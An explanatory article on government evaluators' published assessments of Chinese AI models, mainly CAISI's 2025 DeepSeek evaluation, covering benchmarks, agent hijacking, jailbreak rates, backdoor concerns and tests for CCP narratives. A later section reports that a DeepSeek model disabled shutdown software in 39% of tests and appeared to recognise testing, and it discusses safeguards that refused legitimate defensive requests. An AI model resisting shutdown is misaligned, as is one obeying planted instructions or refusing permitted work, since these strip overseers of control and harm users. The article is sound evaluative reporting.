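# Government evaluators publishing assessments of rival nations' AI models

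## What government AI evaluators do and why they began to test foreign models

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests advanced AI models and reports what they can do and how well they resist misuse. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Japan has an AI Safety Institute.

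CAISI's predecessor first tested models from American companies that had agreed to the tests. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a developer in the People's Republic of China (PRC). It has since published five more assessments of Chinese models, one of them jointly with UK AISI. The Commerce Department calls such systems "adversary" AI. If the United States and China ever agree on limits to AI, someone will have to check that both comply, and an institute with years of experience testing models would be an obvious candidate. It is less clear whether China could accept that institute as impartial, which depends largely on what government evaluators do and for whom.

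### Benchmarks and what they measure

The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* compares it to a standardized test. The article describes DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale AI and CAISSI (CAISI's newer name). It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harmful purposes.

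Other benchmarks use practical tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), used ExploitBench, a public test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen "flags" mark how far an attack gets, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the percentage of available flags captured. GLM-5.2 captured about 21%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 57%.

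Models are trained on vast amounts of public text, which may include published tests. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Evaluators therefore keep the tasks in some benchmarks unpublished, or held out, which also prevents outsiders from rerunning those tests. One of CAISI's held-out benchmarks is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

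Some tests concern misuse rather than ability. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads, so that the agent does the attacker's task instead of its user's. CAISI tests for this by planting such instructions in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and recording whether the model working there carries them out. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. CAISI gave 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. A jailbreak has to get past the model's safeguards against misuse. Developers train model-level safeguards into the model itself, and whoever runs the model can add system-level safeguards, such as a filter on incoming requests.

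The figure that newspapers usually report is the capability lag, the time between a US model reaching a level of measured ability and a Chinese model reaching it. CAISI combines the results of many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together, on one scale. It can then look for a US model with a similar score. The lag depends on which tasks are included. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of about six months. On hacking tasks alone, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026, a lag of four months.

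### Why open weights make consent unnecessary

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through a service. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains that users can also modify such a model and remove its safety controls, which they cannot do with Claude or ChatGPT.

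When a model's weights are public, an evaluator can test it without the developer's permission or help. CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without sending any queries to Z.ai's service. To check its setup, it first reproduced two of the scores that Z.ai had reported.

Governments can assess a foreign model before its weights are published, although UK AISI and CAISI learned less about Kimi K3 this way. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model but was still due to publish its weights. The two institutes ran only some of their hacking tests, which they attributed to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based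 on ExploitBench alone.

Open weights have limits as evidence. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own machines and warned that tests of the companies' services might produce different results, especially on security and safeguards. The weights also do not include a record of how the developer made the model.

Open weights also create an asymmetry between the two countries. Chinese developers have embraced them, while the leading American companies have largely kept their most powerful models behind services they control, as The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the US government can download most of China's best models and study them as closely as it likes, while the Chinese government cannot do the same with America's.

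The US government wanted to test these models in large part because they are openly available, which also makes them easy to test. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown nearly 1,000% since January 2025. American companies were building on Chinese models, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them.

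### Four activities that are easy to confuse

Government evaluators usually test a domestic model under an agreement with its developer, which may give them access before release and remove safeguards that the public cannot. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured the abilities of the American comparison models with system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. Developers can also decline to take part. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the service in May 2025 as somewhere to go to ask "Is this a safe model?", and added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI in federal procurement.

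A rival assessment is a government body's published evaluation of models made in a country that its government treats as a competitor or adversary. It may use the same benchmarks as an evaluation of domestic models, but the developer has not agreed to the test and may first learn of it from the published results. The audience also differs, because the report informs buyers, legislators and the public in the evaluator's country about a foreign product.

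An intelligence estimate is a judgement about what a rival can do or intends to do, and it may draw on secret sources. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in November 2026. The committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex. They also wrote that federal investigations had found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, which a benchmark score could not establish. Readers without clearance have to take such a claim on trust, but anyone who doubts a score on a public benchmark can at least download the model and rerun the test. In practice the two kinds of evidence are used together, and the House report relies on both the secret material and NIST's finding about Z.ai's newest model.

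An international agreement would need verification. A verifier checks whether the parties keep their promises, and the parties agree beforehand to take its findings into account. This requires a rule to check against and an agreed form of access, and CAISI's assessments have neither. Z.ai broke no agreement by releasing a model that can write exploits, and China has never agreed to consider what CAISI publishes. Evaluators could apply the same skills to verification, but they would need the consent of the parties, which CAISI's assessments do not have.

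### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The American body started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki article, puts its initial budget at $10 million and says it had no direct regulatory authority. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and later joined its British counterpart in testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST described such work as joint "pre-deployment" evaluation, meaning tests before a model's release.

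Under President Trump the institute's future was uncertain for some months. The administration left it out of an AI summit in Paris early in 2025. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan for a new name that still had "safety" in it, and an early draft of a press release that kept largely the same responsibilities. The name that Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 had lost the word. (The date follows from ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a post of 4 June by an advocacy group that places the announcement on the Tuesday.)

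The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out six duties for CAISI. Two are duties one would expect of a standards agency. One is to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. The other is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

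Two of CAISI's tasks concern foreign systems. The first is to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. The second is to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger can set off. Backdoors are hard to find with ordinary testing because the model may behave normally until it receives the trigger. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has sections on overall capabilities, hacking, agent security and safeguards, but none on backdoors.

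The fifth duty is to develop test methods and carry out evaluations with other agencies, including the Department of Defense and the Intelligence Community. This makes published testing harder to separate from intelligence work. CAISI's evaluations under its voluntary agreements are unclassified, but outsiders cannot tell how much the agencies that help design its tests also influence which models it tests.

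CAISI's last duty is to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". Lutnick's department thus gave one small centre the job of measuring both sides in a competition while helping one of them win, which is not a mandate for a neutral inspector. According to the announcement, CAISI will also collaborate with the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls and keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations under trade restrictions that includes Z.ai.

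America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, names the adversary that the announcement left unnamed. By NIST's account, the plan directs CAISI to research frontier models (the most capable models of their time) from the PRC and to publish evaluations of them. CAISI presented its DeepSeek evaluation as a response to this directive, and Lutnick introduced the result as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

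### The second renaming

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order covers agencies' websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at every conceivable task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned of confusion. In the order, however, the phrase means whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, although the order also asks for a proposal on whether a new legal definition should go further.

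CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The exact date is uncertain, but the change most likely came in the four weeks after the order. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) records that the centre still published under its old name on 17 September, and by late October FedScoop was calling it "recently renamed".

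In November 2026, the centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, had a new version of the duties. It differs from the Commerce Department's June 2025 list as follows.

| Duty | June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact point for industry | commercial "AI systems" | commercial "SI systems" |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | security of "AI systems"; works with the NIST Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organizations | security of "SI systems"; works with "NIST staff" on the voluntary standards |
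| Voluntary agreements and unclassified tests | "AI developers", "AI capabilities" | "SI developers", "SI capabilities" |
| Capabilities, adoption and competition | "U.S. and adversary AI systems" | "U.S. and adversary SI systems" |
| Vulnerabilities, foreign influence and backdoors | "adversaries' AI systems" | "adversaries' SI systems" |
| Work with defence, intelligence and other agencies | same text | same text |
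| US interests abroad and dominance of standards | "AI standards", with the Information Technology Laboratory | "SI standards", with "NIST staff" |

The duties themselves are unchanged. The order explains the change from "AI" to "SI", but not the removal of the reference to the Information Technology Laboratory, the part of NIST that works on computing standards. That edit may predate the order. The words that matter most to a foreign government reading the list, "adversary", "malign foreign influence" and "dominance", are still there.

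### The published assessments

CAISI issued all of its assessments of Chinese models before the renaming, so they carry the older name. The list also includes assessments by its British and Japanese counterparts.

- **30 September 2025:** CAISI on DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, which NIST summed up as behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption.
- **12 December 2025:** CAISI on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading US ones.
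- **1 May 2026:** CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*; the day comes from a Russian-language article, takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026).
- **July 2026:** UK AISI on open-weight models, with GLM-5.2 the strongest at hacking and four to seven months behind the closed frontier.
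- **17 July 2026:** CAISI (2026) on GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with mixed results on safeguards and security.
- **23 July 2026:** UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, above GLM-5.2 at hacking and well below the newest frontier models.
- **17 September 2026:** CAISI on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date and about four months behind, as The Straits Times reported.
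- **30 October 2026:** Japan's AI Safety Institute on GLM-5.3, with more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

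## The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models

Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked or banned the company's app on government devices because of how it managed data, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. NASA and the US Navy also told employees not to use DeepSeek. These restrictions did not require testing the model, because an app can mishandle data whatever model it uses.

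In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, an early independent test of the model. On its general autonomy tasks, R1 did slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview and was roughly level with the leading models of September 2024. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was comparable to GPT-4o and worse than all the other frontier models. CAISI's evaluation of 30 September 2025 was much broader, including price, security and political content.

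### Models and tests

CAISI tested DeepSeek's original R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1, which came out in August 2025. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were large closed models, GPT-5-mini was a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-5, and gpt-oss was open-weight. GPT-5 came out in the same month as V3.1, so neither had the advantage of being newer.

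Of the evaluation's 19 benchmarks, 13 measured performance and the other six covered agent hijacking, jailbreaking and political narratives. Some of the 19 were public, and CAISI had built others privately with academic institutions and other federal agencies. NIST did not identify the private benchmarks or name the partners in its press release, so readers cannot tell from it how much of any gap in scores comes from tests that only CAISI can run.

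Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service. The results therefore do not cover DeepSeek's app, where the company may have added its own filters.

An evaluator that hosts a model can also lower its scores by accident, for example by choosing poor settings. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI said it used the settings that DeepSeek recommended and checked its setup against the developer's own score, as it later did with GLM-5.2. For V4 Pro, it used the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. CAISI also limited how much text a model could process on each practical task, to one million "weighted tokens" on some benchmarks and half a million on others (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and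 writes). It took the definition of a weighted token from an appendix to the 2025 DeepSeek report. Such limits can affect the results, because a model that works in many small steps may run out of tokens before it finishes.

CAISI called its 2025 findings preliminary, according to the defence-technology news site iHLS and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The word does not appear in the press release.

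### Performance

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks". iHLS reported that the two sides were nearly even in science and general knowledge, and that the American lead in mathematics was slight. DeepSeek could thus answer exam questions about as well as its rivals but completed fewer practical tasks, which usually take many steps and can fail because of one mistake.

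The 20% figure is ambiguous. Suppose V3.1 solved 50 tasks out of 100. "Over 20% more tasks" could mean more than 60 if the percentage is relative to V3.1's score, or more than 70 if NIST meant percentage points, which would double the gap.

NIST named V3.1 as the DeepSeek model but did not say which American model was "the best", and the leader may have changed from one benchmark to the next. If it did, NIST compared the highest of four American scores each time with the score of a single DeepSeek model, which would widen the gap somewhat. This would be a reasonable way to describe the state of each country's technology, but less useful to a company that has to pick one model.

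The direction of the result is probably right, since evaluators using different methods found something similar. METR had already placed R1 behind the leading models of the time. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier on a set of hacking tasks. AISI said this gap was narrower than the one it had measured for open-weight models in its internal tests in 2025. The British figures support the finding that DeepSeek and its open-weight peers were well behind at hacking in 2025, though they do not confirm CAISI's 20%.

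### Cost

Developers charge for access to models by the token, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes at length. CAISI compared the cost of reaching a similar level of performance, which is fairer than comparing token prices. Across the 13 performance benchmarks, one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5-mini.

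NIST wrote in a heading that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the evidence in its release covers only one U.S. model, GPT-5-mini, and one DeepSeek model. The cost comparison is also an average over 13 benchmarks, so it doesn't show on how many of them GPT-5-mini was cheaper.

Another difficulty is that an open-weight model has no single price, because any company with enough hardware can host it and charge what it likes. Princeton's HAL leaderboard, which tracks the cost of AI agents, shows how much this can matter. It has two entries for V3.1, both scoring 20% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench Hard.

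| Entry | Input price (per million tokens) | Output price (per million tokens) | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton HAL's *DeepSeek V3.1* | $0.20 | $0.80 | $4.38 |
| Princeton HAL's *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)* | $0.60 | $1.70 | $12.55 |

Prices on the second list are three times as high for input and about twice as high for output. The test cost 2.9 times as much at those prices, as expected if the model used the same number of tokens in both cases. A buyer at the lower prices would pay 65% less for the same score, a bigger difference than the 35% that CAISI found between V3.1 and GPT-5-mini. Although this is only one benchmark and does not show that CAISI picked the wrong price, it shows that the choice of price could reverse the finding.

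The cost finding was also soon outdated. When CAISI evaluated V4 Pro seven months later, DeepSeek's model was cheaper than the comparable American one, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. Both results have limited relevance to organisations that run the weights on their own machines, because they pay for hardware and electricity rather than by the token.

### Agent hijacking

In an earlier blog post, CAISI had explained how it builds a hijacking test. It used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, which gives an agent tools to act in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and Slack, the messaging program. CAISI tried to hijack an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model, before it published anything on DeepSeek's.

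The 2025 evaluation measured how often agents followed an attacker's planted instructions. Agents built on R1-0528 did so 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulation, some sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, or passed on the user's login credentials. R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most secure model, so the comparison favored DeepSeek. V3.1, DeepSeek's most capable model, sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review.

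A buyer cannot tell from a ratio alone how often an agent will fail. If American agents succumbed to 1% of attacks, DeepSeek's succumbed to 12%, and if the American rate was 5%, DeepSeek's was 60%. If 12 is the ratio of two average rates, the American average was at most about 8%, because no agent can fail more than 100% of the time. The American agents were therefore fairly resistant to the attacks that CAISI tried, though those attacks may have been easier than ones a skilled attacker would write.

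The hijacking finding has the clearest practical consequence of any in the report. A hijacked agent harms its own user, who has done nothing wrong and may never notice. A company that wants an agent to read its email has good reason to avoid one that follows instructions from strangers, whichever country it comes from.

### Jailbreaking

CAISI gave the models openly malicious requests, worded with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, and the American reference models to 8%. Ticong gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models. The two sets of figures must come from different counts, because 94% falls just outside the first range, but the gap between DeepSeek and the American models is about the same in both.

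A small change in the choice of requests could not explain so large a gap. However, the gap shows less than it seems to, because a model may agree to help with an attack and then give instructions that do not work. The result also depends on the jailbreak used, since one may fail on a model that another would defeat, and developers can train their models against well-known jailbreaks.

Jailbreaking also matters less for open-weight models than for closed ones, since people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI noted in its report on GLM-5.2. The test is therefore useful for assessing the risk to a company that runs a public chatbot on DeepSeek and relies on the model to refuse bad requests. It is much less useful for assessing what a determined criminal could do, since the criminal could strip the safeguards from gpt-oss as well.

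### Adoption

CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000%, or roughly elevenfold. Downloads of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had risen by 135%, according to *US government report paints Chinese AI models a security risk*, a news item reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

The count starts from a low base because it begins in January 2025, when R1 made DeepSeek widely known. Downloads are also a rough measure of use. One company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while automated software may download the same files every day. Download counts also don't include people who use DeepSeek through its app.

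NIST stated that the release of R1 "has driven" the adoption of Chinese models. The timing fits, and the release plausibly drove DeepSeek's own growth. The case is weaker for Alibaba's Qwen models, because Alibaba was releasing new ones during the same months.

The release's opening summary lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags behind American models. The only adoption figure in the release is the increase in DeepSeek's downloads, with no American figure for comparison. DeepSeek may well have had fewer users than OpenAI, but that can't be determined from DeepSeek's download growth alone.

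### The press release and Lutnick's statement

NIST was fairly cautious about risk, writing that DeepSeek's security shortcomings and censorship "may pose a risk" to application developers, consumers and national security. Commerce Secretary Lutnick was much less cautious in his statement near the top of the same release. He said that American AI "dominates", that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", and that the weakness "isn't just technical". The table lists the strongest claims alongside the evidence for them.

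| Claim | Who made it | Evidence in the evaluation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI "dominates" | Lutnick | A large lead in software and hacking, near parity in science and knowledge | A lead of similar size in the other subjects |
| DeepSeek models cost more than comparable US models | NIST | GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than V3.1 | Results for other pairs of models |
| DeepSeek lags in adoption | NIST | DeepSeek's downloads grew by nearly 1,000% | Any figure for American models |
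| Relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" | Lutnick | Tests of three models from one Chinese company | Tests of models from any other company abroad |
| Risk to national security | NIST, with "may" | Simulated attacks and test questions | A measurement of harm outside the simulation |

The fourth claim goes furthest beyond the data. "Foreign AI" includes models from France, Canada and South Korea, and CAISI tested none of them. The claim also does not hold for all Chinese models on resistance to hijacking, where DeepSeek did so badly. In 2026, CAISI found that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and judged it probably more robust than other open-weight models. Buyers who sorted models by nationality, as Lutnick advised, would have overlooked this difference.

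With the phrase "American vs. adversary AI", Lutnick likewise presented CAISI's comparison of three companies' products as a contest between two countries. He ended by promising that his department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI", which a reader in Beijing could reasonably take to be the evaluation's purpose.

The press release shaped the news coverage. MeriTalk, which covers technology in the federal government, repeated Lutnick's statement and reported that three DeepSeek models had fallen behind four American models "across almost every benchmark". NIST had claimed only that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model. It had not said that gpt-oss or GPT-5-mini beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and its cost comparison depended on GPT-5-mini and V3.1 performing similarly.

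### Hartford's critique

Eric Hartford, who develops open models including the Dolphin series, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He discloses that he makes uncensored models, so he has a stake in how people regard open models with few safeguards. Several of his objections are still worth testing individually.

Hartford distinguishes three ways of using DeepSeek's models. People who use the company's app or API send their prompts to servers in China. People who download the weights and run them locally send nothing to anyone. For people who use the models through another hosting company, privacy depends on that company. He accuses NIST of blurring these cases by counting downloads while warning of national security risks.

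The distinction is correct, and the press release would have been better with it. But the accusation is mostly wrong, because CAISI tested downloaded weights and the weaknesses it found are in those weights. Counting downloads makes sense for such weaknesses. NIST also didn't claim in the release that the models send data to China.

Hartford suggests that readers run the model at home and monitor their network to confirm that it transmits nothing. This would show whether the files contain a program that contacts a server, but it would not protect anyone against hijacking. An agent that handles email needs a connection to a mail server, and a hijacked agent can send phishing emails through that connection even if the model runs at home.

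Hartford is right that the evaluation provides no evidence of a backdoor. Looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems is among CAISI's duties, but none of the findings in the release concerns one. The tests in the release measured ability, cost, resistance to attack and political content. None was a search for hidden triggers, so the absence of a finding is weak evidence that none exist. Hartford therefore can't know that readers will not find any malicious code or surveillance "because there isn't any", as he claims.

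Those who suspect backdoors have not shown one in DeepSeek's models. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, warned that organisations which build on Chinese models may inherit deliberate backdoors. It cited figures from the security company Protect AI, which had identified over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. Those figures cover the whole platform, not DeepSeek specifically, and they count suspicious files. A file scan would probably miss a backdoor trained into a model. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China still wrote that Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

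Hartford asks why CAISI did not test Llama, Mistral or Falcon. He believes that they would have done badly too, and that open models in general share these weaknesses. CAISI did include an open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, as one of its four reference models. Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" elsewhere in his essay, but does not mention that it was part of the evaluation.

The 8% figure allows a rough check of Hartford's claim. If it is a plain average over all four American models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32% of requests, even if the other three models refused every one, compared with 94% for R1-0528. The limit is lower if CAISI averaged over fewer models. This estimate assumes that gpt-oss was part of the average, and it applies only to the jailbreaking technique that CAISI used. Hartford, who reports no test of his own, may have had other jailbreaks in mind.

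One open model is still a small sample. Its developer had extensive experience in safety training, and results for Llama or Mistral would have helped to separate the effect of openness from that of the developer. For the hijacking test, NIST compared DeepSeek with American "frontier" models, a phrase that may exclude gpt-oss. The later result for GLM-5.2 is more helpful because that model is both open and Chinese, yet it resisted the public attacks. Neither property is therefore enough to explain DeepSeek's weakness.

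Hartford attributes the weakness to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. Later tests give this some support. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) measured how often two newer DeepSeek models gave harmful answers. Without any attack, V3.2 did so 0.33% of the time and V3.2-Speciale 11.67%. Under jailbreaks, the rates were 9.6% and 45.33%. The requests and attacks differ from CAISI's, so these results don't show that DeepSeek improved from 94% to 9.6% in a few months. But two models of the same generation, from the same company, differed almost fivefold under jailbreaks, which suggests that the developer's training choices matter a great deal.

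He also complains that CAISI did not test early American models such as GPT-3. Testing them would help show whether DeepSeek was simply at an earlier stage, but it would not help a buyer choosing among the models on sale in September 2025.

Hartford writes that NIST provided no methodology for its cost claim. This is true of the press release, but the full report explains some of its methods, and CAISI later referred readers to it for how it counts tokens. His objection to private benchmarks is stronger, as is his complaint that CAISI looked for Chinese bias in DeepSeek's models but not for American bias in the others.

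Hartford concludes that the evaluation is industrial policy and "not a neutral technical evaluation". Lutnick's statement is good evidence that this is true of the press release. Hartford could have added that CAISI works closely with the makers of all four reference models but had no such relationship with DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* explains that the AI Action Plan tasked CAISI with collaborating with leading American developers.

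A motive does not make the measurements wrong, though. Hartford does not dispute that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak or that they scored lower on some benchmarks. He disagrees with Lutnick about what those results imply, and his argument is the stronger one. CAISI has also since published results that are awkward for its own department's message, including V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. This is some evidence that CAISI reports what it finds, although praising a rival's products can also serve a government that wants to restrict them.

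### Other critics and defenders

The evaluation's defenders mostly accepted its findings. Axios quoted one as saying it "confirms what people have long warned", namely that Chinese models are easier to subvert and more likely to spread the party's narratives. *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, concluded from the results that the United States was ahead "for now". This reading fits the data better than Lutnick's, because a benchmark score describes particular models at a particular time.

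Concern about DeepSeek's safety extends beyond Washington. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that describes itself as independent, ran 34 tests on a newer model, V4.1 Flash-1017, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun said that DeepSeek gave it no money, computing resources or special access. It found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate was 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

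Fangcun mainly tested whether the model would overstep its instructions without an attacker, so its results neither confirm nor contradict CAISI's. It used DeepSeek's public interface, whereas CAISI used the model's weights. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested and might behave differently in normal use.

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) poses a more serious challenge to how CAISI's findings have been used, although it is not about the DeepSeek report. It describes an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026. Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a model from another American company, but the model's safeguards made it of little use. A Chinese open-weight model then helped far more. The article argues that assumptions about national origin and strong guardrails would hide this difference.

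The requests in CAISI's jailbreaking test were openly malicious, and a good model should refuse them. But defenders often have to ask for similar things, such as an explanation of how a piece of malware works. A model that refuses both kinds of request would score very well on the test but be useless to Hugging Face during an attack. CAISI would also have had to count refusals of legitimate requests to distinguish such a model from one that refuses only malicious requests, and NIST reported no such count.

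## Testing models for a government's political narratives

The DeepSeek evaluation also measured how often models repeated the political claims of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). According to the newsletter Lingua Sinica, America's AI Action Plan had called for a Commerce Department programme to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with CCP talking points and censorship". The instruction appears in a section on ensuring that frontier AI protects free speech and "American Values".

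US officials had already run similar tests on DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. According to a memo described by Pakistan Today (2025), the Chinese models were more likely than American ones to support Beijing's claims in the South China Sea. When officials asked about Tiananmen Square, DeepSeek's answers repeatedly emphasised "stability and social harmony". Newer versions of the Chinese models showed more signs of censorship than older ones. A State Department official said the government might publish such evaluations to raise awareness of the risks of ideologically aligned AI.

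### How CAISI computed the score

CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Chinese, according to Daily Security Review. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. In its later report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI defined the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model aligns with when it answers a question. CAISI also referred to "narrative flags", which appear to be the talking points that a grader looks for.

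Suppose a grader checks one answer for four talking points and finds one. That answer scores 25%. If the grader checks the next answer for five talking points and finds none, that answer scores 0%, and the model's average over the two questions is 12.5%.

The people who write a test's list of talking points decide what it counts as propaganda. NIST's press release does not specify who wrote this test or whether people or another AI model graded the answers. CAISI refers readers to Section 7 of the full DeepSeek report for the method.

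Under this definition, a refusal repeats no talking points, so a model that refused all 190 questions would score 0% unless CAISI had a separate rule for refusals. Yet CAISI labels the results as a measure of censorship, with higher scores meaning "more censored".

### DeepSeek's results

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed "four times as many" inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American reference models. The rates behind this ratio were low. V3.1 aligned with misleading talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to Ticong, while the American models did so in 2–3%. (Ticong gives shares of responses, whereas CAISI's later definition refers to shares of talking points.)

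V3.1's rate was about twice the American models' rate in English and four to six times their rate in Chinese. NIST's ratio covers DeepSeek's models together, so it probably also reflects R1 and R1-0528, for which Ticong gives no percentages.

The difference in English may be due to chance. If Ticong's figures are shares of 190 responses, V3.1 repeated a misleading claim in nine or ten English answers, and a typical American model did so in four to six. In Chinese, V3.1 would have done so in about 23 answers, which is much harder to attribute to chance. This rough calculation suggests that the finding depends mostly on the Chinese-language results.

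CAISI later called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai as showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled version DeepSeek had released by then. The report also found that the model often answered sensitive questions with standard government framing. R1-0528 was also the DeepSeek model that best resisted hijacking, so a buyer who chose it for security would have got the company's most censored model.

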